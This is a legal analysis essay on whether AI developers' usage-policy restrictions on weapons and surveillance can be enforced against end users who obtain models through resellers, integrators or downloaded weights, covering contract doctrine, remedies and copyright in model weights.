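# Enforceability of field-of-use restrictions on AI models passed through integrators and resellers

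## What is a field-of-use restriction, and how do models reach users the developer never met?

A field-of-use restriction is a term that lets someone use a thing for some purposes but not for others. For example, a photographer might let a newspaper print a picture beside a news story but not in an advertisement, and a software company might sell a cheap home edition on the condition that nobody uses it to run a business.

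AI developers, the companies that train models and set the terms for others' use, impose such restrictions on a large scale. A developer publishes a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, and makes it binding by referring to it in a contract. These uses range from spam to nuclear weapons, and the restrictions on weapons and surveillance have led to the sharpest disputes.

A contract needs two parties, though, and many people who use a model have never dealt with its developer. They rent it from a cloud company, buy software that contains it, or download a copy. Whether the developer's bans can still be enforced against them depends a good deal on how they got the model.

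### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the Claude models, and the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents. The policy bars users from building or running software for weapons functions, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also says they may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent" by monitoring such things as location, movements, communications or associations, whether live or in data they already hold. Examples of this prohibited tracking include facial recognition and predictive policing.

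OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use" and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They are less strict about police, intelligence and national security work in general, for which a customer first needs OpenAI's review and approval.

The restrictions that apply to a particular user may differ from the published text. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners for particular uses. Developers can also change their terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms, the overwhelming majority of which let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time. Anyone who wants to show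 that a user broke a restriction must therefore first establish which version applied to that user at the time.

Anthropic states that its policy applies to anyone who submits inputs, including customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of products that integrate Claude. An end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the model. This wording shows whom Anthropic intends to bind, but whether it binds them depends on who agreed to what, and with whom.

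### Ways of passing a permission on

A parking space can explain most of the vocabulary. If the owner of a space lets a neighbour park there, the neighbour has a licence, which is permission to use something that still belongs to someone else. If the owner also allows the neighbour to give visitors permission to park, each visitor has a sublicence. If the neighbour moves away and the next tenant takes over the whole arrangement, including its duties, that is an assignment. Resale is what a shop does when it buys kettles from a wholesaler and sells them to the public.

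Now suppose that the owner forbids car repairs in the space and makes the neighbour promise to impose the same rule on every visitor. That promise is a flow-down clause. Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only its parties. If a visitor takes an engine apart in the space, the owner therefore has a contract claim against the neighbour but generally not against the visitor, who made no promise to the owner.

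Developers' contracts deal with most of these. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft let the agency build Claude into products for its own users, but forbid resale without Anthropic's approval and assignment without its written consent. Under OpenAI's May 2025 standard business agreement, the customer may not resell access to its account and promises that it "will not permit End Users to" breach OpenAI's policies. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for Claude on Google's cloud required the customer only to use "reasonable efforts" to keep its users within the policy.

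Those last two clauses make the customer responsible for what its users do, or for trying to control it. Neither is a full flow-down, because neither in itself requires the customer to write the ban into its own contracts. An end user could therefore break the developer's policy without having agreed to it.

### Four routes to an end user

| Route | Who signs with whom | Who sees the prompts | Who can switch the model off |
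| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct hosted access | End user with developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hosted access through a cloud reseller | End user with the cloud company, often on the developer's terms as well | Cloud company or developer, depending on the cloud and the model | Cloud company, and the developer where it runs the model itself |
| Model inside an integrator's product | End user with the integrator or its reseller; integrator with the developer or a cloud company | Integrator, and whoever hosts the model | Integrator, for one customer; the host, for the integrator's whole account |
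| Weights on a closed network, or published | Closed network: the operator with the developer or its partner. Published: a public licence, which nobody signs | Whoever runs the machines | Whoever runs the machines |

With hosted access, the model stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner, and the user sends prompts and receives answers. When access is direct, one company supplies the model, contracts with the customer and enforces the terms. A business becomes OpenAI's customer by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or using the service. OpenAI may then use the customer's content to enforce its policies, and may suspend a customer that violates them. Anthropic also monitors for breaches and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off the user.

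Even here, the developer's right to suspend service can be narrower than its restrictions on use. The agreement for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration (the federal purchasing agency) approved on 30 April 2026, contains the same promise to obey the policies. But it lets OpenAI suspend the service only where the law requires this or a "Security Emergency" makes it necessary, so a breach of policy is no longer enough by itself.

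Resellers sell access to a model without building a new product from it. With some resellers, the developer still has a direct contract with the user. When a government agency buys Claude through Carahsoft, for example, Carahsoft handles the order and payment, but the agency's agreement on use is with Anthropic, which may ask the agency for information to verify how it uses Claude.

With a cloud reseller, the harder question is who sees the prompts, which varies by cloud. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for the newest Claude models (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2) for up to 30 days and may review them, because the developer requires human review as a condition of access. The developer does not receive them. AWS keeps no prompts or outputs for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8,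 so no one can review them later. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated systems look for violations of AWS's own policies or the model provider's. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks those policies or does not answer its questions.

This arrangement is only months old. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* still required customers of the newest Claude models to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic. According to InfoQ (2026), cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected that Bedrock's whole value was in being a neutral intermediary between companies and model providers. By November, AWS had taken over the review and no longer shared prompts with Anthropic.

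Anthropic is much more directly involved when customers use Claude through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says Anthropic runs the model and processes the data there. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team. For OpenAI models on the same cloud, Microsoft's own service processes the data and monitors for forbidden uses. Under the 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic was told how much a customer used its models but received none of the content. Whether Anthropic could ever read a police force's question to Claude would therefore depend on where the force bought its access, even if the model were the same.

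An integrator builds the model into its own product and supplies that product to others. Developers invite this; xAI, for example, lets business customers bundle its models into their products and offer the result to end users. The end user signs with the integrator, or with a reseller of the integrator's product, and may not know which model is inside. The developer may not know who the end user is, either. OpenAI's policy requires prior approval for a platform that gives third parties direct access to the company's models, but not for an application that merely uses a model to power its features. An ordinary integrator can therefore take on customers OpenAI has never heard of.

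Prompts from such a product arrive under the integrator's account, and the integrator's software has often composed them, so OpenAI may be unable to tell from the traffic who the end user is. Cutting off a single user can also be difficult. OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend an end user's account, and can suspend it itself if the customer fails to act. But someone who reaches the model only through an integrator's application may have no such account. OpenAI would then have to persuade the integrator to drop that user, or cut off the integrator and every other customer of the product.

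The last route does not use the developer's servers. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable machines. A developer may deliver weights to a closed network, such as a classified government system, or publish them for anyone to download.

A developer may be unable to see how its model is used on a closed network, even when its terms are in force. Claude reached the US military through partner platforms and contractors' products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the usage limits there were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the model or enforce the limits by technical means. A monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool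 could not block anything. A developer that publishes its weights has even less control, since it has no account to suspend and copies often lose their licence terms as people share them.

### A worked chain

Suppose a developer bans mass surveillance in its usage policy. An integrator accepts the developer's standard agreement and builds an analytics product on the model that finds patterns in social media posts, location records and camera logs. A reseller that supplies software to public bodies sells the product to a police agency. When demonstrations begin, the agency uses it to track the organisers' movements and list the people they meet.

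This almost certainly breaks the policy, if the policy resembles the real ones. Anthropic's clause uses nearly the same words to prohibit tracking people through their movements and associations without their consent, and OpenAI would have had to approve the police use beforehand. The breach lies in how the agency used the product, which may itself be permissible. Anthropic allows aggregated or anonymised analysis, so the same software could lawfully estimate the size of a crowd for a transport authority.

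The developer contracts with the integrator, the integrator with the reseller, and the reseller with the agency, but the developer has no contract with the agency. For this chain and every route in the table, the questions are whether the ban binds the end user, whether anyone can detect a breach, and whether any remedy would stop the use.

Whether the developer's ban binds an agency that gets the model through a reseller depends first on the agency's contract with the reseller. That contract may repeat the ban, link to it, or omit it. If it omits the ban, the developer needs a right it can enforce against an agency with which it has no contract.

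Even a binding promise is of little use to a developer that never learns of the breach. If the model runs on Bedrock, AWS may hold the prompts and the developer none. A request to summarise 400 posts and list recurring names could come from a market researcher or a detective. The integrator is better placed to detect a breach because it knows its customer is a police agency, but it also earns money from the sale.

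Damages for breach would not by themselves take the product away from the police. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, an integrator's liability for breach generally cannot exceed what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, although the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Cutting off the model would stop the tracking, at least until the integrator replaced it with another model, and a host can cut off its own customer whether or not the agency agreed to any terms. If the integrator had instead installed the weights on the agency's own machines, the developer could win on the first question and still have no hosted access to cut off.

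## Whom does a contractual ban bind after the model is passed on?

The developer in the example chain writes only the contract with the integrator. Whether its ban on mass surveillance binds the police agency therefore depends on what the developer made the integrator promise and what the agency agreed to.

### Three ways to draft the ban

In the simplest draft, an own-use promise, the integrator agrees not to use the model to track people without their consent. If the integrator sells software built on the model to the police, who use it to track protest organisers, the integrator can reply that it only sold software and tracked nobody. On a strict reading, nobody has broken a promise to the developer, so the developer has nobody to sue.

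If the integrator also promises not to permit misuse by its end users, as in OpenAI's standard agreement, it can be in breach because of what the police did. The meaning of "permit" is still open to argument. An integrator that knew about the tracking and kept serving the agency has surely permitted it, but one that sold through a reseller and never looked at a prompt has a fair argument that it did not.

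A flow-down clause goes further by also requiring the integrator to write the ban into its own contracts. The clause has to cover the whole chain. If it covers only the integrator's direct customers, the integrator can comply by binding the reseller, which would not have tracked anyone anyway, while the agency's contract contains no ban.

If everyone passes the ban on properly, the agency has promised the reseller not to track people, and the reseller can sue if the agency breaks that promise. The developer cannot sue the agency, and it may not have a claim against the integrator either, because the integrator promised to pass on the ban and did so. A flow-down clause can therefore work as drafted and still leave enforcement to a reseller with strong commercial reasons not to sue a police customer. A careful developer also makes the integrator responsible for what end users do, or requires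 it to act when it learns of a breach.

The strongest way to draft the ban is to give the developer a claim against the agency itself. The agency can accept the developer's terms, for example on a screen at first login, or the reseller's contract with the agency can name the developer as a third-party beneficiary.

| Draft | Developer's claim against the integrator | Developer's claim against the agency |
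| --- | --- | --- |
| Own-use promise | None, unless the integrator also promised not to permit misuse by others | None |
| Flow-down clause | For leaving out the ban; for the tracking itself only if the integrator answers for end users | None, though the reseller can sue if its contract contains the ban |
| Agency accepts the developer's terms | For failing to show users the terms, if the integrator promised to | For breaking its promise to the developer |
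| Agency's contract names the developer as beneficiary | For leaving out the clause, if the integrator had to secure it | For breaking its promise to the reseller, which the developer may enforce |

Whichever draft the developer chooses, the agency must agree to something. A developer can write in its contract with the integrator that the policy applies to "all end users", but that does not bind an agency that never accepted it. People can usually gain rights under a contract that others made, but not duties. A partial exception is that someone who claims a benefit under the contract may have to accept the conditions attached to it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, contrast this with intellectual property (IP): "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't."

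### When a click counts as agreement

Software users rarely sign anything, but US courts accept much weaker evidence of agreement than a signature. Henderson and Lemley describe how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sorts online terms. With "clickwrap", users must press a button or tick a box to agree, and courts enforce the terms. With "browsewrap", the owner posts terms on the site and treats any visit as acceptance, and courts do not enforce them. A "sign-in wrap" falls between the two, with a notice near the button telling users that they accept the terms by continuing. Whether sign-in wrap terms are enforced depends largely on the page's layout, because most courts want the notice to be reasonable and the link to be conspicuous.

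Terms can bind users who never read them, as long as the users had a fair chance to see that there were terms and did something that showed agreement. Newman and Sawicki cite a 2014 study by Yannis Bakos and colleagues in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

Courts refuse to find a contract when users had no reasonable chance to see the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software by clicking a button, and the only mention of a licence was further down the page, out of sight. A federal appeals court held that they had not agreed to the licence. Terms can also fail when users don't need an account to get access. Henderson and Lemley discuss *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), in which Meta sued Bright Data for collecting posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected the contract claim because the company could reach the public posts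 without logging in.

In the worked chain, the developer's best evidence would be a login screen in the integrator's product that displays the usage policy and requires an officer to accept it before continuing. Even then, the officer must have had authority to accept terms for the agency. A link to the policy on the product's "About" page would probably have no effect, and some products lack even a link. Henderson and Lemley found a third-party website offering the image generator Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page.

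Organisations often buy software on an order form, which may refer to terms kept elsewhere. Suppose the agency's form includes the line "use is subject to the model provider's usage policy", with a link. California courts will treat the policy as part of the contract if the reference is clear, it was brought to the agency's attention, and the terms are easy to find. But the contract is still between the agency and the reseller, so the agency's promise to follow the policy is made to the reseller. The developer needs some further right before it can sue on that promise.

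The link also raises the question of which version of the terms applies, because most providers can change their terms at any time. But in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a telephone company could not bind an existing customer to new terms just by posting them on its website. If the agency signed in June and the developer added the surveillance ban in November, the developer would want proof that somebody told the agency about the change.

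Proof may be difficult in general. The Austrian law firm Schönherr points out in *Licences for local AI models* (2025) that under Austrian law someone would have to prove that the user and the model's provider had a contract, and that the user has very little reason to help. A developer that relies on an integrator's login screen should therefore require the integrator to record who accepted which version, and when.

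### Enforcing a promise made to someone else

If the agency made its promise only to the reseller, the developer can still enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, provided the contract was meant to benefit the developer. US law distinguishes intended beneficiaries from incidental ones, who can't enforce the contract. For example, when a parent pays a teacher to give a child piano lessons, the child is an intended beneficiary. A shop that hopes to sell the family a piano is an incidental one, so it has no claim if the teacher stops turning up.

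California's Supreme Court set out a fairly strict version of the test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must show that it would in fact benefit from the contract, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting it sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. An employee had sued her employer's payroll company, claiming it had miscalculated her wages. She lost on this point, even though employees benefit from correct payslips, because her employer had hired the company for its own convenience.

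A developer would face the same objection. A reseller and a police force that sign a contract for analytics software are trying to buy and sell software, and are unlikely to be thinking of the developer's interests. A ban copied from the developer's policy is some evidence that they meant to protect the developer, but a clause that names the developer and lets it enforce the ban is far better. Apple does this in its App Store. Its minimum terms for app makers' own licences make Apple a third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce the licence against the user.

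The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes the drafting simpler. An outsider may enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to confer a benefit on the outsider and nothing shows that the parties meant otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, so "the provider of any AI model in the product" would be enough. Without an express right, the developer would have to argue that a ban on tracking people confers a benefit on the developer itself, although the more natural beneficiaries are the people whom the police would otherwise track. Commercial contracts also commonly exclude rights under the Act, and an integrator that copies in the developer's ban but leaves its standard exclusion in place could defeat the developer's claim by accident.

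A beneficiary's right is also weaker than a direct promise. In both the US and England, the agency can generally use defences against the developer that it would have had against the reseller, such as that the reseller misled it into signing. The developer avoids this if the agency itself clicked to accept the developer's terms.

The closest live test in the US is a lawsuit over software in a smart TV. Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, bought a Vizio TV in 2018. The TV contained software under the GNU General Public License, version 2 (GPLv2), which lets anyone copy and change a program but requires companies that distribute it to make the source code available. The Conservancy asked Vizio for the code, considered the answers inadequate, and sued in 2021. It did not write the software, so it sued as a buyer, arguing that Vizio's licence from the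 programmers was partly for the benefit of people who buy the TVs.

The AI developer is at the top of its chain, whereas the Conservancy is a customer at the end of one, seeking to enforce a duty that Vizio, in the middle, owed to the programmers at the top. Like the developer, the Conservancy has to show that the parties to a contract meant an outsider to have rights under it. According to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024), the court let the case continue in December 2023 and held that federal copyright law did not displace the contract claim.

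The Conservancy has a second argument, which does not depend on being a beneficiary. A menu on the TV offered the source code on request, and the Conservancy says its employee accepted the offer by asking for it. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reported the judge's provisional view that this request had created a direct contract. The judge provisionally rejected the beneficiary argument, mainly on procedural grounds. But in February 2026, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, the court sent both arguments to trial. The parties disputed the evidence about the licence's intent and the facts about who had asked for the code and when.

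The judge took a January 2026 trial date off the calendar, as Kühn (2026) complained in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* then gave 10 August as the start of a jury trial. The Conservancy's case page lists the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", and there seems to have been no verdict by early December.

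A win for the Conservancy would help AI developers only a little, because GPLv2 mentions outsiders and a bare ban on surveillance doesn't mention the developer. Under GPLv2, a company can comply by offering the source code to "any third party". The people with the most to gain might be those the police tracked, especially where a policy forbids tracking someone "without that person's consent". They could argue that the ban is meant to protect them, but they would be unlikely to succeed because they would still have to pass the *Goonewardene* test and overcome any clause excluding outsiders' rights.

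### Reaching an agency that promised nothing

If the agency never agreed to the ban in any form, the developer can try suing it for the tort of inducing breach of contract. The tort goes back to *Lumley v Gye* (1853), in which a theatre manager persuaded an opera singer to break her contract with a rival, and the court allowed the rival to sue him.

In California, the developer would have to prove that it had a valid contract with the integrator, that the police agency knew of the contract and set out to disrupt it, and that a breach and some loss followed. The developer probably could not prove this, because the agency bought a product from a reseller and may never have heard of the contract. If the integrator promised only to restrict its own use, there may be no breach to induce. If the integrator had to pass the ban on to its customers and forgot, it broke its contract without any encouragement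 from the agency.

The tort does work against buyers who knowingly evade a restriction. After the Second World War, new cars were scarce in Britain, and buyers had to promise the motor trade's association not to resell them within a year. In *British Motor Trade Association v Salvadori* (1949), the court held dealers liable for buying cars they knew were covered by this promise. An AI developer could try to put the agency in a similar position by writing to tell it about the restriction. If the agency then pressed the integrator to keep the service running, and the integrator had promised not to permit surveillance, the developer would have a respectable claim, but only over what the agency did after the letter.

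The other possibility is to attach the restriction to the product itself, so that it binds whoever has the product next. Lawyers call this a servitude, a familiar device in land law. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), the owner of the garden in London's Leicester Square had sold it to a buyer who promised to keep it as a garden. A later owner, who knew of the promise but had not made it himself, wanted to build there. The court stopped him. In a 1928 article, "Equitable Servitudes on Chattels", the Harvard law professor Zechariah Chafee asked whether goods, or chattels, could carry restrictions in the same way.

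Courts have mostly held that a contractual restriction on goods does not bind later buyers. In *Taddy v Sterious* (1904), a tobacco company printed a minimum price on its packets, with a notice that anyone who accepted the goods agreed to it. A retailer bought the tobacco from a wholesaler, knew about the notice and sold for less. The English court held that the condition did not attach to the tobacco, so it did not bind the retailer. There are a few exceptions. In 1926 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held the buyer of a ship to a charter that the buyer had known about, but an English judge refused to follow that decision in 1958.

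The main objection is the practical burden on buyers of finding out which restrictions apply. Land stays where it is, lasts for centuries and often has a public register where a buyer can look up restrictions, but there is no such register for everyday goods such as kettles. If every object could carry rules from every company that had ever sold it, buyers would have to investigate even the most ordinary purchase. Molly Shaffer Van Houweling's "The New Servitudes" (2008) applies this concern to software licences that try to bind each new holder of a copy.

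Henderson and Lemley reach a similar conclusion for AI. Courts dislike restrictions on the later use of things that the person imposing them does not own. The cases that approved such restrictions on software generally involved terms attached to a particular copy and shown on screen to each new user, which is close to an ordinary click agreement. The argument for enforcement is weaker still with hosted access, because the agency receives answers from a server and never holds a copy of the model to which a restriction could attach.

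### What the developer can get from a court

According to Henderson and Lemley, by 2025 no developer had tried to enforce its AI terms through monetary penalties or an injunction. The only enforcement was account suspension by some platforms. Predicting what a court would award is therefore partly guesswork, although the general rules are well settled.

Damages, the usual remedy for a broken contract, are nearly useless here. They are supposed to put the claimant in the financial position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. Had the police obeyed the ban, they would have sent fewer prompts and the developer would have earned less. The developer may have suffered in other ways, for example if customers left after newspapers reported the tracking, but it would get only a token sum unless it could prove that they left for that reason.

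English courts let a claimant take the other side's profit instead only in exceptional cases, such as that of the double agent George Blake, whose memoirs broke a promise of secrecy to the intelligence service. The developer is therefore unlikely to recover the integrator's profit. Courts sometimes award the fee that the claimant could have charged for releasing the other side from its promise. But in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018) the UK Supreme Court limited such awards to breaches that take away something like a valuable asset, and held that breaking a promise not to compete did not qualify. A promise not to permit surveillance seems even less like an asset.

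The parties can instead agree on a sum in advance, say $50,000 for each customer contract that lacks the ban. In England, the sum must not be out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that interest need not be financial. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed a retail park's free two-hour limit by nearly an hour. The car park's operator lost no money, but the UK Supreme Court upheld its £85 charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in making people leave on time. An AI developer could likewise argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping its model from being used for mass surveillance. California's courts look for a reasonable relationship between the sum and the damage the parties could have anticipated when they signed, which is harder to show when the expected financial loss is close to zero.

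An injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, suits the developer's aim better than damages. A US court will usually want proof of harm that money could not repair, so the difficulty of pricing the breach helps the developer, as long as it can show real harm. English courts are often more willing to enforce an express promise not to do something. Similarly, in the Vizio case, Baker Botts notes that the Conservancy may struggle to show damages but could still get an order to hand over the code.

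However, the order has to be against a party that accepted the ban. If the agency accepted it, the court can order the agency to stop tracking people. If only the integrator did, the court can order the integrator to stop supplying a product in breach of that promise. A US federal injunction also covers people who know about the order and actively help the integrator defy it, which might include the reseller, but it does not make an independent customer a party to the contract. The developer may also have to start in private arbitration, since 51% of the terms that Newman and Sawicki examined send disputes there, and an arbitrator generally has no power over an agency that never agreed to arbitrate.

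Other remedies depend on what the developer wrote into the contract. An indemnity obliges the integrator to cover certain losses, typically the cost of claims by outsiders. Newman and Sawicki found indemnities in virtually all the terms they studied. If the organisers sued the developer, an indemnity could cover its legal fees, but it would not stop the tracking. An audit right helps the developer detect misuse by letting it inspect records. Like the ban, however, it binds only the integrator, so the developer needs a further promise, passed down the chain, to see the agency's records.

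The developer can end the integrator's licence and stop supplying the model without proving loss, if the breach is serious enough or the contract gives it that right. If the model is hosted, this would cut off the agency and the integrator's other customers. The developer would also lose the fees from all of them, so it might hesitate to terminate over one police force.

If an integrator forgets to pass the ban on to its customers, the developer first needs to find an express duty to do so, because it should not expect a court to supply one. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), a separate ruling on the television software, the Orange County Superior Court held that GPLv2 did not oblige Vizio to let owners reinstall modified software while keeping their TVs working. The licence could easily have included such a duty, and the judge found the absence of the words "dispositive".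 An integrator could argue the same way if its contract forbids surveillance but never mentions the integrator's own customers.

Suppose the contract does state the duty. The integrator paid the developer $500,000 last year, of which $20,000 came from the police agency's prompts. If the ban had been in place and obeyed, the developer would have earned $20,000 less, so its ordinary damages are nominal. If the organisers sue and the developer spends $200,000 on its defence, a suitably worded indemnity could recover that. An agreed sum of $50,000 for omitting the clause might be enforceable in England but is more doubtful in California. A liability cap like OpenAI's would limit the total to about $500,000 unless the integrator's conduct amounted to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which mere forgetfulness probably would not.

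The developer could also ask a court to order the integrator to add the ban now. But the integrator needs the reseller's consent to change their contract, and the reseller needs the agency's consent to change theirs, so both may have to wait for renewal. If the integrator cuts the agency off in the meantime, and its contract with the reseller doesn't allow that, the reseller can sue the integrator for failing to supply what it sold.

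## Can the developer sue a stranger for infringing rights in the model?

Property rights, unlike contracts, bind everyone, so the owner of a parking space can have a stranger's car towed even though the stranger never promised to keep out. If the developer in the worked chain had a property right in its model that covered surveillance, it could sue the police agency even if the agency had agreed to nothing.

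Copyright is the obvious right to sue on, because software companies have relied on it for decades. It would also make damages easier to claim. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), Judge Callahan explained why a software company might prefer to sue for infringement rather than breach of contract. A copyright owner can claim the infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work without proving a loss, and can ask for an injunction and legal fees. It can also sue people further down the chain who have no contract with it.

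To get these remedies against the agency, the developer would have to show that it owns copyright in the model and that tracking people with the model infringes that copyright, and both claims are doubtful.

### When breaking a licence infringes copyright

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe, such as copying a program. If a term is a condition, the permission depends on it, so anyone who breaks the term has no permission. A covenant is a separate promise, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. Suppose a film distributor lets a village hall show a film provided that it does so on a Saturday, and the hall also promises to sweep up afterwards. The hall infringes copyright if it shows the film on a Sunday, but only breaches its contract if it doesn't sweep up.

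Conditions can work even in a free public licence. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that gave away DecoderPro, a program for setting up the chips in model trains. Its licence let anyone copy, change and distribute the code "provided that" they marked their changes and met other terms. Matthew Katzer's company allegedly put parts of the code into a rival product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction.

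In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Judge Hochberg (2008), writing for the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, disagreed. Under California contract law, "provided that" usually introduces a condition, so Katzer could be an infringer. It didn't matter that Jacobsen charged nothing, because giving code away can bring other economic benefits, such as a better reputation and free improvements.

Even so, Jacobsen did not get the injunction when the case went back to the trial court, which ruled in 2009 that there was no evidence of harm. The parties settled the following year. Courts in California once presumed irreparable harm in copyright cases, but the Ninth Circuit dropped that presumption in 2011. A developer that proves infringement therefore still has to prove irreparable harm to get an injunction, much as it would in a contract case.

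The *MDY* case is much worse for AI developers. Blizzard runs the online game World of Warcraft. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the game's early levels automatically, and took in $3.5 million from 120,000 licences. Blizzard's terms banned such bots. Blizzard argued that running the game copies it into the computer's working memory, that a player who used a bot lost permission to make that copy, and that MDY was therefore helping thousands of people to infringe. The trial court agreed.

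The Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the decision for two reasons. First, Blizzard had drafted the ban as a promise rather than a condition of the licence. Second, a breach infringes copyright only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work, and Glider neither copied nor altered the game. Better drafting could have fixed only the first problem. Callahan borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which someone may make one copy of a book but must not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only break the contract, because copyright law gives nobody an exclusive right to read.

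The court rejected Blizzard's argument because almost any use of software involves a copy in memory, so an owner "could designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement". The only exception it suggested was failure to pay.

### Applying this to surveillance

A developer can easily turn its ban into a condition by writing "you may use this model provided that you do not track people without their consent". But tracking protest organisers doesn't copy, distribute or adapt the model, just as using Glider didn't copy the game. The agency's computers may copy the model into memory during the tracking, but Blizzard made the same argument about its game and lost.

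The developer's best reply is to limit the copying itself. Callahan cited an earlier case in which a licensee had probably infringed by using architects' plans for a project outside its licence, because the new project may have required new copies. A developer could similarly permit copies of its weights "for any purpose except surveillance". If the agency installed a new copy just to track people, it would resemble that licensee. If it had installed the model to estimate crowd sizes and began tracking people later, it would look more like a Glider user. It would be odd for infringement to depend on when the agency installed the model, and a court might well reject the distinction.

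A condition on distribution would give the developer a stronger claim. Suppose the developer lets the integrator distribute copies of the weights "provided that every customer accepts the surveillance ban", and the integrator leaves the ban out. Distribution is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, so this resembles *Jacobsen*, where Katzer distributed code without the required information. The agency would then have an unauthorised copy and would probably infringe by running it, even if it didn't know about the missing term. The developer could therefore have a better copyright claim against an agency that never saw the ban than against one that accepted and broke it.

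### Who makes the copy

All of this assumes that the agency copies the model, which it does if it runs the weights on its own machines. Running the model requires loading the weights into memory, and the Ninth Circuit has treated such loading as copying since *MAI v. Peak* (1993). Another appeals court held in 2008 that data held for only 1.2 seconds was too fleeting to count, but weights usually stay in memory for as long as the model is running. US law allows the owner of a copy of a program, as opposed to a licensee, to load it in order to use it, so the developer's claim may depend on whether delivery of the weights counted as a sale.

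With hosted access, only the developer or cloud company loads the weights, and it is entitled to do so. The agency never copies them, so it cannot infringe copyright in them by sending a forbidden prompt. The same is true of an integrator that only passes prompts along. A claim that the integrator assisted infringement would also fail, because it requires someone else to have infringed.

The 2008 case may complicate this, because it also held that cable customers, rather than the cable company, made the copies when they told a remote recorder to save a programme. A customer who starts a private server, causing it to load a model, might likewise be the one making the copy. An ordinary prompt differs because it goes to a model that is already loaded.

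Rights in the model's outputs don't help the developer much either. Henderson and Lemley think developers have no copyright in outputs. Under the US Copyright Office's guidance, a work needs a human author, and if an output has an author, it is more likely to be the user. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms gave users its rights in outputs "subject to" their compliance with the terms, so one could argue that Anthropic still owned the reports generated by a user who broke the terms. But if Henderson and Lemley are right, Anthropic had no copyright in those reports to begin with.

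### Whether there is copyright in the weights

Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to the weights. The Copyright Office requires a person to have "actually formed" the expression in a work, and compares someone who prompts an AI to a customer giving instructions to an artist. Engineers choose the training data and method, but the training process sets the billions of weights. Henderson and Lemley think engineers may therefore have even less control over the weights than a user has over the answer to a prompt.

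They also argue that weights are functional because they are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. US copyright does not cover a "process" or "method of operation", however valuable. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) takes a similar view and traces the rule to an 1879 Supreme Court ruling that copyright in a book about bookkeeping did not cover the bookkeeping method. McCabe argues that leaving such things unowned is a deliberate choice that helps competition, so courts should not treat it as a gap to fill.

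The strongest objection comes from a comparison with ordinary software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though few people can read it. Somebody who downloads a model copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their argument doesn't depend on whether people can read the weights.

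Developers could also point to the many choices their engineers make. Training a frontier model involves thousands of decisions about which data to keep, how to mix it and which behaviour to reward, and researchers can now edit some features of a model quite precisely. This is the most promising reply, because copyright requires only a little creativity. But the choices have to show up as expression in the finished work, which is why someone who breeds a new rose isn't the author of the flower. A developer would have the best chance with the parts of a model that engineers shaped by hand, but these are a small share of the whole.

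A related argument is that the model is a compilation, like an anthology whose editor owns the selection but not the poems. A carefully chosen dataset might qualify, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping nearly everything on the internet and filtering it automatically is creative enough. Even then, the copyright would cover the dataset. Copying the weights would infringe it only if they were substantially similar to the dataset, and a file of numbers that predicts text rarely resembles a collection of web pages.

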